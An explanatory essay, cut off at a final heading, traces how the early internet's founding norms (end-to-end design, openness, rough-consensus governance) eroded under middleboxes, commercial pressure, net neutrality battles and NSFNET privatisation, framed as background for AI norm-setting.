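# How the early internet's founding norms eroded, and what that implies for setting norms in AI

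## Who built the early internet and what norms they set

The internet grew out of research that the US Department of Defense funded from the 1960s onwards. For its first two decades, its users were mostly researchers, many of whom were also building it. These engineers came to share a set of norms, which are shared expectations about how members of a group should act, whether or not anyone writes them down or enforces them. The founding norms were end-to-end design, openness, and what people now call multistakeholder governance. Companies and governments with far more at stake later put pressure on all three. This history has drawn new interest because AI developers face similar choices. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines the internet as one of four precedents, alongside nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering, and treats consensus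 on norms as a key theme in each.

### Packets, hosts and protocols

A computer that sends or receives data over the internet is called a host, or endpoint. The sending host splits a message into small blocks called packets and labels each with its destination address. Machines called routers pass the packets along, sometimes by different paths, and the receiving host reassembles them. To exchange data, all these machines have to follow a shared set of rules, called a protocol. The Internet Protocol (IP) covers addressing and forwarding, while the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the hosts and makes sure that everything arrives, in order. A standard is a published specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Internet standards are voluntary, so one that nobody implements has no effect.

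Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently developed packet switching in the 1960s. Telephone networks instead reserved a channel for each conversation. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts how IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies favoured a kind of packet switching that imitated these reserved channels, to protect their existing revenue.

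### From the ARPANET to the IETF

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) sponsored the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, which began running in late 1969. It linked four sites: the University of California's campuses at Los Angeles (UCLA) and Santa Barbara, the Stanford Research Institute and the University of Utah. ARPA's contractors built the network, and there were few enough of them for one office to keep track of. *The problem of future users*, a history of the internet's naming system, describes a directory that Elizabeth Feinler, head of the network's information centre, wrote out by hand in 1973. It included telephone numbers for the contacts at each site.

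Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP in 1974. Cerf also chaired an international group of network researchers, which in 1975 proposed its own protocol to the telephone industry's standards committee. Telecom engineers dominated the committee and rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as chair and joined Kahn at ARPA, where, in Russell's account, the two had control over the work and its setting. ARPA used that control on 1 January 1983, when it stopped supporting the ARPANET's older host protocol and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection.

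The bodies that set internet standards formed around this circle. The Internet Activities Board (IAB), a committee of senior researchers, oversaw the architecture. David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chaired the board from 1981 to 1989. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in 1986, wrote the standards in working groups. By the early 1990s the IETF had its own management, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and two or three layers of organisation separated a working group from the IAB.

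### RFCs, rough consensus and running code

The engineers recorded their work in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Steve Crocker, a graduate student at UCLA, wrote the first in April 1969. In the third, he set loose rules for the series. Anyone at any site could write a note, it could contain any thought or suggestion, and authors should put speed ahead of polish. Crocker hoped to keep readers from assuming that anything in writing was authoritative.

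In 1971, for example, each site kept its own list of nicknames for the other hosts, and Peggy Karp of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, proposed a standard list in RFC 226. Robert Braden of UCLA replied in RFC 239 that programmers should not inflict their midnight decisions on all future users. Jon Postel, then a graduate student, suggested a plain format in RFC 236, the institution's name followed by the computer's, and the information centre based the official list on it. The RFC series has since come to include the internet's formal standards, along with many papers on procedure and principle. *This is not how we imagined it* (ten Oever, 2021) treats RFCs as policy documents as well as technical ones.

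The IETF makes decisions by rough consensus. It has no formal membership, so there is no defined group of people who could vote. Participants argue until a proposal has overwhelming support, and a few holdouts cannot block it. A contributor to *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a mailing-list exchange from 2026, translates "rough consensus" as "strongly dominant agreement". Participants also give most weight to designs that someone has built and shown to work, a habit known as "running code".

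Both habits set the IETF apart from its main rival. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of network protocols that won backing from computer companies, telephone companies and many governments. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Dave Crocker (2013) recalls that engineers in both camps started with long, differing lists of requirements. The OSI committees tried to satisfy every requirement, while the internet's engineers looked for the ones the lists had in common, which gave them something smaller that they could deliver sooner.

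### The three founding norms

End-to-end design gives the endpoints of a network the functions that only they can perform completely, such as checking that a file has arrived intact. The network between them does little more than forward packets. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark wrote down the argument for this design in a 1984 paper, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Decades later, the principle came up in nearly every interview ten Oever held with IETF engineers.

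Openness means that anyone may connect, read and implement the standards, and help write them. Steve Crocker's 1969 rules already included the last part, at least for people at ARPANET sites. A more formal version appeared in August 1992, when Cerf, then president of the new Internet Society, which was bringing the IAB into its organization, asked for procedures that would give everyone with an interest in a standard a fair opportunity to be heard. Engineers often mention openness together with permissionless innovation, the ability to deploy a new application or protocol without asking anyone in the network. One of ten Oever's interviewees gives the World Wide Web as the typical example, because Tim Berners-Lee simply built it and other people downloaded it. Ten Oever treats permissionless innovation as a separate principle, but it can also be seen as a result of the other two, because inventors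 don't need the consent of anyone in the middle of a network that only forwards packets and whose standards anyone can use.

Multistakeholder governance is decision-making shared by engineers, companies, civil society and governments, with no single group in charge. Of the three norms, it has the weakest claim to be a founding one in its present form. The early community practised self-government by engineers, and the best-known written statement of that practice is a line on a slide that Clark showed in 1992. The wider formula came from diplomats, who adopted the Tunis Agenda at a United Nations summit in 2005. It described internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, each in its own role.

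### The revolt of 1992

Clark wrote his slide during a quarrel. By 1991 the internet's engineers feared running out of addresses. IP addresses were 32 bits long, which allows about four billion, but administrators wasted many by handing them out in large blocks. The tables that routers use to find paths were also growing too fast. An IETF group studied both problems and recommended a short-term remedy but reached no conclusion about the long term. The IESG wanted six more months to compare proposals.

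The IAB met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992, and its chair announced the outcome on 1 July. In *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group*, Chapin (1992) explained that the IETF was to plan a new version of IP based on CLNP, an OSI protocol with much longer addresses. Chapin argued that the usual practice of letting many proposals compete was too risky, because growth might overwhelm the internet before a winner emerged. He also admitted that the step went against the community's traditions.

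On paper, the plan conceded little to OSI. In its draft *IP Version 7* (1992), the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) kept TCP and the existing applications and insisted that the IAB and IETF retain control over any changes to the protocol. Many engineers disliked OSI too much to care about these limits. One of them, Marshall Rose, had written in a 1990 textbook that OSI technology was ugly compared with the internet's.

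The IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, two weeks after the announcement. *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (Davies, Clark and Legare, 1992) gives the attendance as 687, a record. According to Marten Terpstra's *IETF trip report*, the IAB withdrew its position on the first day, yet the Thursday evening session still turned into a large debate about the relationship between the IAB, the IETF and the Internet Society. The dispute over addressing had become a dispute over who was entitled to decide. Clark's slides for a talk that week, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), gave this answer: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

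The line later appeared on T-shirts. Clark was less confident in the rest of the talk. He told his colleagues that they were bad at setting long-term direction and at growing their processes to match their size, and he asked them to work out how a community could agree on an acceptable process. Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, notes that Clark gave the talk again at the IETF's twentieth-anniversary meeting.

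Participants still disagree about what drove the revolt. Russell writes that the engineers howled in protest and sacked their leaders for heresy, and he blames a prejudice that closed their minds to anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who sat on the IESG at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning a fair contest, and that the engineers were angry because the IAB cut the contest short. The proceedings support his first point, since they list the CLNP-based proposal among those still under consideration after the meeting. Steve Crocker (1994), in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)*, adds that many if not all IAB members thought they were offering advice. Chapin's message did invite discussion, but it also rejected the IESG's timetable and deliberately left out every alternative, which helps explain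 why engineers took it for a ruling.

"Sacked" slightly overstates the result. A working group under Steve Crocker spent the autumn on the question, and its members and critics exchanged some 20 megabytes of email. The settlement moved the final say on standards from the IAB to the IESG, which was one step closer to the people doing the work. A committee of seven volunteers, drawn by lot if more came forward, would choose the members of both bodies for two-year terms. Volunteers needed only to have attended two IETF meetings. Dave Crocker wrote in another *OSI* message that only respect for the IAB's members had saved it from abolition.

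### Why the norms were cheap to keep

The revolt showed that the engineers would defend their procedures against their own leaders, but not whether they would defend them against anyone with money or legal power. Little had tested that before. According to Russell, public funding had shielded the work from international politics and economics. In 1992 the National Science Foundation, DARPA (formerly ARPA), the Department of Energy and NASA, all US government bodies, still sponsored the Cambridge meeting. The subsidy made openness easy. Companies could implement the internet's protocols for free, whereas ISO sold paper copies of the OSI standards.

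The community was also small. *Towards the Future Internet Architecture* (Clark, Chapin and colleagues, 1991) attributes the architecture to "a small group of network researchers" in the late 1970s. In 1982, Clark wrote that the whole internet had no more than 25 active networks and a few hundred hosts. In a group that small, someone who broke a norm could expect to hear about it from people he knew.

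Advertisers also had no audience to buy on the early internet, and nobody had much reason to collect data about users, because the managers of the subsidised backbone kept commercial traffic off it until 1992 and Berners-Lee released the web to the public only in 1991. The public paid the network little attention, which began to change in 1988 when a self-copying program known as the Morris worm spread across it and made the news. Clark, who chaired the IAB that year, complained in his 1992 slides that he had learned of the worm from the *Today* show.

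OSI gives a rough idea of the problems openness caused when participants already had commercial interests. ISO's rules gave any interested party the right to take part. Everyone at the first full meeting in 1978, Russell writes, had market interests to protect, and IBM's representatives exploited disagreements among the others. When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design, they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complex. Russell concludes that openness helped to kill the project. The comparison with the internet is imperfect. Noel Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, finds Russell's history fairly accurate but gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start, since a network is worth more to each user when more people are already on it.

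Political scientists' standard account of how norms take hold comes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in 1998 described a three-stage life cycle for norms among states. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people persuade others to adopt a norm. Once enough have adopted it, a cascade begins, and the rest follow largely because they want to belong and look respectable. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The early internet fits this cycle reasonably well, from Steve Crocker's notes of 1969, through the spread of TCP/IP and its community in the 1980s, to the outrage of 1992, which suggests that most IETF engineers had by then internalised the idea that nobody should decide for them. But the cycle doesn't cover what happens to an internalised norm when the stakes later rise and the norm becomes harder to follow. Norm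 erosion is the loss of a norm's influence on behaviour, and it can go a long way while people still profess the norm.

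## End-to-end design and the equipment that undermined it

End-to-end design is a clear case of norm erosion. IETF engineers still endorse it, but network operators and their customers have filled the path between hosts with equipment that departs from it. The norm began as a narrower engineering argument about which machines should do which jobs.

### The file-transfer argument

Most designers of data networks in the 1970s made the network responsible for reliability. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the address registry APNIC, recalls in CircleID's *The End of End-to-End?* that each switch kept a copy of the data until the next switch confirmed its arrival. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, objected that the network could never fully ensure reliability by itself. Under their end-to-end argument, a network may offer its own version of a function that belongs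 at the endpoints, but only to improve performance.

Their main example is moving a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk. A program on A reads the file and passes it to A's communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B. Software on B puts the data back together and hands it to the half of the program that runs there, which writes the file to B's disk.

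Each step can go wrong. A's disk may return bad data. Software on either machine may make a mistake while copying. A processor or memory chip may briefly fail. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet. Either machine may crash halfway through. The network causes only one of these five problems.

Suppose, for example, that in every 10,000 transfers the network damages ten files and the hosts damage two. A perfect network would reduce the damaged files from twelve to two. Anyone who can't accept two bad files would still have to check every file on arrival, and that check would also have caught the ten that the network damaged.

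The check Saltzer and colleagues proposed uses a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After writing the file, B reads it back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the result differs from the original checksum, the transfer starts over. A damaged file can occasionally produce the right checksum by chance, but a longer checksum makes this as unlikely as the application requires.

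Programmers at MIT had learned the same lesson by accident. Machines called gateways connected several local networks there, and the system checked each packet as it travelled from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. At that rate, a file of 100 kilobytes has roughly a one in ten chance of damage on each pass, and a file of one megabyte has a chance of about 63%. The source files of an operating system passed through this gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to compare the damaged files with old listings by hand.

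Saltzer and colleagues saw a use for reliability inside the network. Checking only at the end works badly when the network loses many packets, because a long file will almost never arrive whole. They gave the example of a network that loses one message in a hundred, but even a tenth of that loss rate is too high for a large file. If each packet has a 99.9% chance of arriving, a 10,000-packet file has a 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, chance of arriving whole. A program that resent the whole file after each failure would need about 22,000 attempts on average. If the network repaired enough losses to reduce the rate to one packet in a million, the same file would arrive whole 99% of the time. So the network can prevent most of these repeated attempts without being perfect, but the final check is still needed for whatever it misses.

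Hosts can make much the same saving themselves by resending only the missing packets, as TCP does. The end-to-end argument doesn't settle which approach is better. A repair inside the network is faster because it covers a shorter distance. But it adds overhead for every application, including those that don't need it, such as a voice call, where a tiny gap does less harm than a delay.

### From placing functions to protecting users

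Over the next two decades, engineers came to expect much more of the principle. *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, which Kempf and Austein (2004) edited for the IAB and which also appeared as RFC 3724, traces the change. By 1996, in RFC 1958, the principle had become a rule that only the hosts should keep the information their conversation depends on, so that it would be lost only if a host itself failed. Engineers called this fate-sharing. By 2004, engineers also valued the principle because it protected users' choices and made new services easy to launch, neither of which had been part of the original argument.

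In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Clark and Blumenthal (2000) describe an "Internet philosophy" of freedom of action, user empowerment, users' responsibility for what they do, and a lack of controls inside the network. They thought the end-to-end arguments had fostered this philosophy by letting people install new software and run whatever applications they chose. Kempf and Austein add that installing software was far easier than persuading a series of internet service providers (ISPs) to modify their networks.

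But this wider norm doesn't follow from the file-transfer argument. Saltzer and colleagues showed that a network can't fully do certain jobs for hosts that want them done. Whether a network may do things hosts don't want, such as blocking their traffic, is a separate question. The original paper even accepts one such case, in which an organisation encrypts everything that leaves its machines in case a user or program tries to leak secrets.

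Clark and Blumenthal acknowledged that the end-to-end arguments offer no obvious way to reason about a third party who insists on coming between two willing hosts. Most people raised with free speech will side with the hosts if they are dissidents and the third party is a repressive government, but many become less sure when the hosts are called terrorists instead.

*A Critical Review of "End-to-End Arguments in System Design"* (Moors, 2002) argues that where a function belongs depends on trust and responsibility. Moors points out that most programs skip the end-to-end check that the file-transfer argument calls for. They rely on TCP to check the data and never read the file back from the disk, even though TCP can't detect an error that occurs while the disk is writing. Programmers accept this because they trust their own machine but not the network. If they trusted the network as much, they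 could leave the checking to it.

The same reasoning led Moors to conclude that some functions suit the network better, and his main example was congestion control. When too many packets arrive at a router, some senders have to slow down. TCP leaves this to the hosts, which raise their sending rate gradually and cut it sharply when packets go missing. Moors objected that congestion occurs in the network, that the operator is responsible for protecting each customer from the others, and that a host that refuses to slow down gets more bandwidth. He called it naive to expect altruism on a commercial internet.

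Hosts nevertheless still control their own sending rates. *A QUIC Progress Report* (Huston, 2025) describes the same pattern of raising the rate slowly and cutting it quickly, and the free-for-all that worried Moors hasn't happened. One possible reason is that the sender's software sets the rate, and the sender is now often a large company's server. Moors's general point still holds. The original argument depends on endpoints cooperating and on nobody else having a legitimate interest in what they send, and both assumptions were safer in 1984 than in 2002.

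### Translators, firewalls and traffic management

A middlebox is a device on the path between two hosts that does more than forward packets. Operators, companies and households installed large numbers of middleboxes from the 1990s onwards, usually for sensible reasons.

Address translation was a response to the address shortage that had set off the revolt of 1992. The internet was doubling in size every year, and according to *How We Measure* (Huston, 2025), one important size of address block would have run out in 1994 without some remedy. The IETF began handing out addresses in more flexible amounts. In 1994, two engineers also published a stopgap called network address translation (NAT), which lets all the machines on a local network share one public address.

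A laptop behind a home router has a private address that can't be used outside the house. When the laptop sends a packet to a website, the router replaces the private address with the household's public one. It also puts in a port number to identify the connection, and records the change in a table. When the reply arrives, the router finds the port number in its table and restores the laptop's address. An incoming packet that matches no entry could be meant for any machine in the house, so the router drops it.

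The laptop can therefore act as a client, which starts conversations, but not as a server, which waits for others to start them, unless somebody adds a permanent entry to the table. The table also breaks fate-sharing, because if the router restarts and loses the table, conversations fail even though both hosts are working.

Address translation was meant as a stopgap, but it lasted. In the mid-1990s engineers designed a new version of IP, called IPv6, with far longer addresses. Thirty years later, according to Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects websites, only 29% of the requests that could have used IPv6 did. The company thinks address translation is part of the reason, because it let operators make the supply of older, shorter addresses last longer.

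Firewalls were a response to a loss of trust. By 2004 some users were attacking others, and many of the rest had neither the skill nor the interest to secure their own machines. Kempf and Austein consider this loss of trust perhaps the most important change of the preceding 15 years. A firewall compares each packet with a list of rules and drops those that fail. A common rule admits a packet from outside only if a machine inside has asked for it. Ten Oever accepts that this is sound security, but like address translation, it also prevents the machines inside from acting as servers. He notes that many smartphones can't act as servers, even though they have more processing power and storage than the early web servers did.

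Operators manage traffic to improve performance. Nobody notices an email that arrives a few milliseconds late, but late video data causes a visible hiccup. A management device reads packet headers to identify the type of traffic, then prioritises, slows or blocks some packets. TCP makes this easy because its control information travels unencrypted. According to Huston, a device can even change the field that shows how much data the receiver is ready to accept. The sender then slows down, and neither host can see why. Traffic management can put a new service at a disadvantage against one the operator favours, although it doesn't turn a host into a client.

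Programmers found ways around these devices. Two people who are both behind translators can't call each other directly, so internet telephone services used a server that both could reach to put them in touch. Other programmers disguised their traffic as ordinary secure web browsing, which almost every firewall lets through. Huston describes these methods in his CircleID essay. The methods worked, but many made a conversation between two users depend on a server that someone else ran.

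Middleboxes were only one reason most hosts became clients. Clark and Blumenthal observed that end-to-end design leaves users to install, configure and update a lot of software, and that many would rather use software on somebody else's server. Few households would run their own mail server today even if every device had a public address.

*Tussle in Cyberspace*, a 2002 paper by Clark, John Wroclawski, Karen Sollins and Robert Braden, called these conflicts "tussle". Operators, users, companies and governments want different things from the network, and each group pushes the design its own way. In ten Oever's summary, the paper argued that designers should leave room for this tussle because a rigid design will break under it. Kempf and Austein took up the idea, describing internet standards as "an arena for conflict" and warning engineers against treating end-to-end design as a fundamentalist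 principle. They expected that if the IETF ignored the pressures from business and government, another technical community would serve those interests with less understanding of the consequences.

### Why SCTP failed and QUIC spread

Each middlebox solved a local problem, but together they made the network harder to change. This is called ossification, and it means that new protocols can no longer be deployed because equipment in the network rejects traffic it does not recognise. Two protocols designed for similar purposes illustrate the problem.

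Both were meant to fix a weakness in TCP. A web page consists of many files, and a browser can fetch them all over a single TCP connection. TCP delivers everything in order, so one lost packet holds up all the data behind it, including files that have already arrived intact. The Stream Control Transmission Protocol (SCTP) avoids this by carrying several independent streams in one connection. The IETF standardised it for telephone networks in 2000 and later adapted it for general use.

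SCTP did everything its designers expected in the laboratory. One of its developers told ten Oever that it also ran well on private networks whose owners controlled all the middleboxes, but that too many things stood in the way on the public internet. Many translators and firewalls drop packets that use any transport protocol other than TCP or the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), a minimal protocol that adds little more than port numbers and a checksum to IP. The header of every IP packet contains a number that identifies the transport protocol inside it. A translator also needs the port number to do its work, and most translators can find it only in TCP and UDP.

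Google began work on a protocol called QUIC in about 2012. *A Look at QUIC Use* (Huston, 2022) dates QUIC's first public release to August 2013, in the software that the Chrome browser is built on, and its adoption as an IETF standard to May 2021. QUIC also carries separate streams, but it travels inside UDP packets, which middleboxes already accept. It encrypts nearly all of its control information along with the content, so devices on the path can't read or alter it. Its code sits in the browser instead of the operating system, so a browser update is enough to change it.

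Google also controlled both endpoints, since it owned a leading browser and some of the busiest servers in the world. Huston (2025) explains in *Triggering QUIC* that new protocols often stall because each side waits for the other. Server owners and browser makers each gain little from a protocol that few on the other side support. Google could switch QUIC on at both ends for a small group of users, measure the result and try again. If QUIC failed to get through, the browser could fall back on TCP. Operators had little reason to block QUIC, because doing so would have made Google's services slower for their own customers. By January 2018, according to figures that ten Oever cites, QUIC carried 42.1% of Google's traffic and between 2.1% and 9.1% of all internet traffic.

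Ten Oever concludes that only a company with this much control could overcome ossification. The comparison with SCTP doesn't quite prove this, because QUIC differed both in having Google behind it and in being hidden inside UDP. Browsers now run SCTP inside encrypted UDP packets too, as part of the WebRTC system for video calls, and in that form it crosses the public internet without much trouble. So running inside UDP probably explains how QUIC got past the middleboxes, while Google's position at both ends explains how it reached so many users so quickly. A small team could also run its protocol inside UDP, but it would still have to persuade browser makers and server owners to adopt it at the same time.

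Standardisation has not removed the browser makers' influence. Chrome and Apple's Safari use different methods to check whether a server supports QUIC. Chrome waits for a notice in the server's first reply, while Safari looks for a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Both methods are IETF standards, but no standard requires a browser to support both, so anyone who wants to offer QUIC to all visitors has to provide both signals. Huston considers this a failure of the standards process, which he thinks should choose between equivalent methods.

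Most users' browsers now fetch content over QUIC when a site offers it, but fewer than half of websites use it. Huston runs about 30 million tests a day to see whether users' browsers will fetch an image over QUIC. In June 2025, about 70% of users' browsers did so after repeated requests. The share was above 75% in most countries but only 15% in China. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, found in July 2026 that 40.0% of them used HTTP/3, the version of the web's main protocol that runs over QUIC.

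The share of actual requests that use HTTP/3 is lower still and falling. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, puts it at 20.2% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 23.0% a year earlier. Part of the gap between ability and use arises because Chrome makes its first connection over TCP and may never need a second if that one stays open. Automated programs also contribute because they often rely on older software, and their share of requests rose from 30.1% to 35.5% over the same year. TechnologyChecker plausibly attributes much of the recent shift towards older protocols to these programs, though it has no explanation for a steep fall in Japan.

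### Did the founding principles undermine one another?

SCTP and QUIC are the main evidence for ten Oever's larger claim that the internet's founding principles "cannibalized themselves". He took part in 11 IETF meetings between 2014 and 2018, interviewed 25 experienced engineers, and analysed mailing lists and RFCs. In his account, openness let anyone connect, and the resulting growth used up the addresses and brought in people whom others couldn't trust. Operators could add equipment without asking anyone's permission, so they dealt with both problems by installing middleboxes. The middleboxes violated end-to-end design, and ossification then took away the freedom to deploy new protocols. The IETF, whose long-time participants like to say that they are "not the protocol police", had no means of preventing any of this.

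This account fits firewalls well. A network that anyone can join will include attackers, and end-to-end design leaves defense to each host, which most users can't secure themselves. Openness and end-to-end design conflict here, and better engineering could ease the conflict but probably not remove it.

Address translation is a less clear case. Openness produced the growth, but the shortage also arose because the engineers, expecting a much smaller network, chose 32-bit addresses. The same growth would have caused no shortage with the longer addresses of IPv6, so the conflict between the principles came from a design decision that could have been different.

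The thesis is weakest on traffic management. Ten Oever suggests that operators who changed how they managed their networks were practising permissionless innovation. But that term usually refers to the freedom of people at the edge. An operator who slows other people's traffic is using a different freedom, which can defeat the first. The operators' motives were also largely commercial. Kempf and Austein report that basic internet access had become a commodity with low profit margins, and that some providers wanted to sell something more lucrative. Ten Oever also gives money a large role, writing that economic drivers prompted the interplay among the principles. This is a more modest claim than that the principles destroyed themselves.

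His interviews with 25 senior engineers are a good guide to how the IETF's leading participants understand their own history, but they can't show how many protocols failed because of ossification, or how many would have failed anyway for lack of demand. Most of his argument about new protocols rests on one failure and one success.

Later data partly support his view that recovery favours large companies. Among websites that use HTTP/3 and whose reverse proxy (a service that stands between a website and its visitors) is known, 95.0% used Cloudflare in March 2026, according to W3Techs (2026). Cloudflare is by far the largest such service, so a high share is expected, and the figure excludes sites that don't use one. Still, it shows that QUIC has spread well beyond Google largely because another big company turned it on for its customers. Visitors' encrypted connections to those customers' websites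 end at Cloudflare's machines rather than at the websites' own servers.

Huston reached a more cheerful conclusion in his CircleID essay, written before QUIC. He argued that middleboxes had pushed end-to-end design up into the applications, which had come to detect interference and work around it, and that the principle was thriving as a result. He and ten Oever are partly talking about different things. End-to-end design has held up well as a rule for placing functions, and QUIC has put more functions out of the network's reach than TCP ever did. But it has largely failed as a promise that all hosts are equal, and ten Oever notes that QUIC does nothing for a host that can't receive incoming connections.

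### Network neutrality

Encryption can stop an operator from reading a packet, but the operator can still slow down or block traffic based on its source. Supporters of the end-to-end norm therefore turned to the law to require network neutrality, the idea that companies selling internet access should neither control how customers use the network nor discriminate among content providers. Neutrality covers only part of the norm. Neutrality rules would stop an operator from blocking a rival's video service, but they would not remove translators or household firewalls.

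In the United States the task fell to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* traces the effort to voluntary guidelines from 2005, which the FCC tried to enforce against a provider in 2008. The provider was Comcast, a cable company whose equipment had been cutting off file-sharing connections by sending forged packets that appeared to come from the other host. An appeals court overturned the FCC's order in 2010.

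The FCC adopted formal rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024. Their survival depended on how internet access was classified, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" heavily, as it does a telephone company, but has little power over an "information service". A federal appeals court had ruled that the FCC could impose neutrality only if internet access was a telecommunications service. The FCC classified it as one in 2015, as an information service in late 2017, and as a telecommunications service again in April 2024. Courts upheld the first two decisions, even though they contradicted each other, because the Chevron doctrine required judges to accept any reasonable reading of an unclear law by the agency in charge.

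The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the new rules in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*, and struck them down on 2 January 2025. It read the law for itself and decided that internet access is an information service because it lets customers obtain and use information from others. The court called the rules a "heavy-handed regulatory regime", as CFO Dive (2025) reports. But it ruled on what the Act means, not on whether neutrality is good policy, and Congress could still settle the matter with a new law.

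Operators also have reasonable arguments for their position. Streaming and video calls fail if packets arrive late, and Kempf and Austein agree that a customer who pays for a certain quality has a right to it. Someone has to stop a few heavy users from slowing down everyone else, and Moors's argument about congestion implies that the operator should do it. Operators also protect customers who can't protect themselves. Finally, their investors expect a return on building networks that other companies use to sell films and advertising.

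These are good reasons for managing traffic but weaker ones for favoring particular companies, since an operator can put all video calls ahead of all downloads, whoever provides them. Clark and Blumenthal worried less about traffic management itself than about operators who offered better service only inside their own networks, sometimes tied to particular applications. Money spent on these closed services reduces the incentive to improve the open one. Huston's CircleID essay also casts doubt on the commercial argument. He reviewed about 20 years of attempts to earn more by adding features to the network and found the results disappointing at best.

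By removing the FCC's authority over internet access, the court's decision also made it harder for the agency to block state neutrality laws, a side effect that operators may regret. Appeals courts have held that the FCC can't override state rules in an area where it has no authority of its own. California, Washington and New York already had neutrality measures, and the Congressional Research Service expected that other states might follow.

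The argument has since moved to how far the federal government can restrain the states. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group argued in September 2026 that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices. The federal government can also offer states money. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that in November California told the federal agency in charge that it would accept $1.8 billion for broadband but did not believe it had to stop enforcing its net neutrality law in return.

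## How an open network came to run through a few companies

Net neutrality rules cover only internet access providers. Much of what those providers' customers do online now depends on a few other companies, even though the norm of openness still lets anyone set up a server. Concentration is the share of a service or layer of the network that its few largest providers hold. It grew after the US government gave up its research backbone, partly because of what the engineers had left out of the protocols.

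### From NSFNET to private carriers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for NSFNET, the internet's main long-distance network in the late 1980s. It opened the network in 1986 to connect universities with five supercomputing centres. Two years later Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, rebuilt the network with IBM and the telephone company MCI, and traffic was soon doubling every seven months.

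Congress had authorised the NSF to support computing mainly for research and education, and the NSF took this to rule out commercial use. Its acceptable use policy allowed researchers to announce new products to each other but barred advertising of any kind. The regional networks that linked campuses to the NSFNET backbone could sell service to businesses, but they had to keep the businesses' traffic off the backbone. Some of them faced having to run one network for universities and another for everyone else.

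The NSF relaxed the ban in stages. In March 1991, according to the history site Living Internet, it admitted companies' research arms if they were doing open scholarly work. That year, three commercial providers set up their own exchange so they could pass any kind of traffic to one another without using NSFNET. In 1992 Congress changed the law. Historydraft's *Act 42 U.S.C* explains that the NSF could now support researchers' access to networks that also carried other traffic, so NSFNET could connect to commercial networks.

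Complaints about market power began before the handover was complete. Merit, IBM and MCI had created a non-profit company, ANS, to run the backbone, and in 1991 ANS opened a commercial subsidiary. Rivals objected that they couldn't send commercial traffic over a backbone their competitor ran under a government contract.

In 1993, the NSF published a plan to replace its NSFNET backbone with competing carriers rather than a single successor. The carriers would connect to one another at four exchange points. Regional networks would receive a subsidy, phased out over four years, to buy service from carriers that connected there. NSFNET linked more than 50,000 networks in 93 countries when the NSF switched it off on 30 April 1995.

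Coyne (2026) argues in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* that industry leaders had narrowed the government's options to a restricted research network or a fully private one, leaving little room for a private network with public rules. But privatisation did produce competition among carriers. Ma, Lui and Misra (2012) report in *On the Evolution of the Internet Economic Ecosystem* that the price of long-distance carriage fell by around 20% a year. Privatisation alone therefore doesn't explain why a few firms ended up with so many of the services that run over those carriers' networks.

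### The missing payment and identity functions

David Clark illustrates part of the problem with a 1995 conversation, which he recounts in Woods (2026), *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*. An economist friend told him that the internet "is about routing money, and routing packets is a side effect", and that Clark had botched the protocols for routing money. When Clark protested that he hadn't designed any, his friend replied that this was the failure he meant.

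A packet carries the addresses of two hosts, but it has no field for a price or a person's identity. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "payment required", but they never specified how a browser should respond to it. A newspaper that wanted to charge two cents for an article had no standard way to collect the money from its readers. Card companies could handle larger purchases, but their fixed fees made payments of a few cents pointless. Many sites turned to advertising instead.

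The internet also lacked a good way to establish who someone was. Clark points out that an email address is a poor substitute for an identity, because it is easy to pretend to be somebody else. Each website therefore kept its own list of accounts and passwords. Later, the largest platforms let people sign in to other companies' sites with a Google or Facebook account, which was convenient and made those accounts harder to give up.

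In Clark's view, firms such as Facebook grew rich by solving problems that the original design had ignored, and anyone who wants a decentralised system should think about the economics first. This explains why companies had an opening, but not why so few of them filled it. A payment protocol, for example, would still have needed companies to hold the money and deal with fraud, and a few large networks dominate the card business even though it has had common standards for decades.

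### Why the largest companies kept growing

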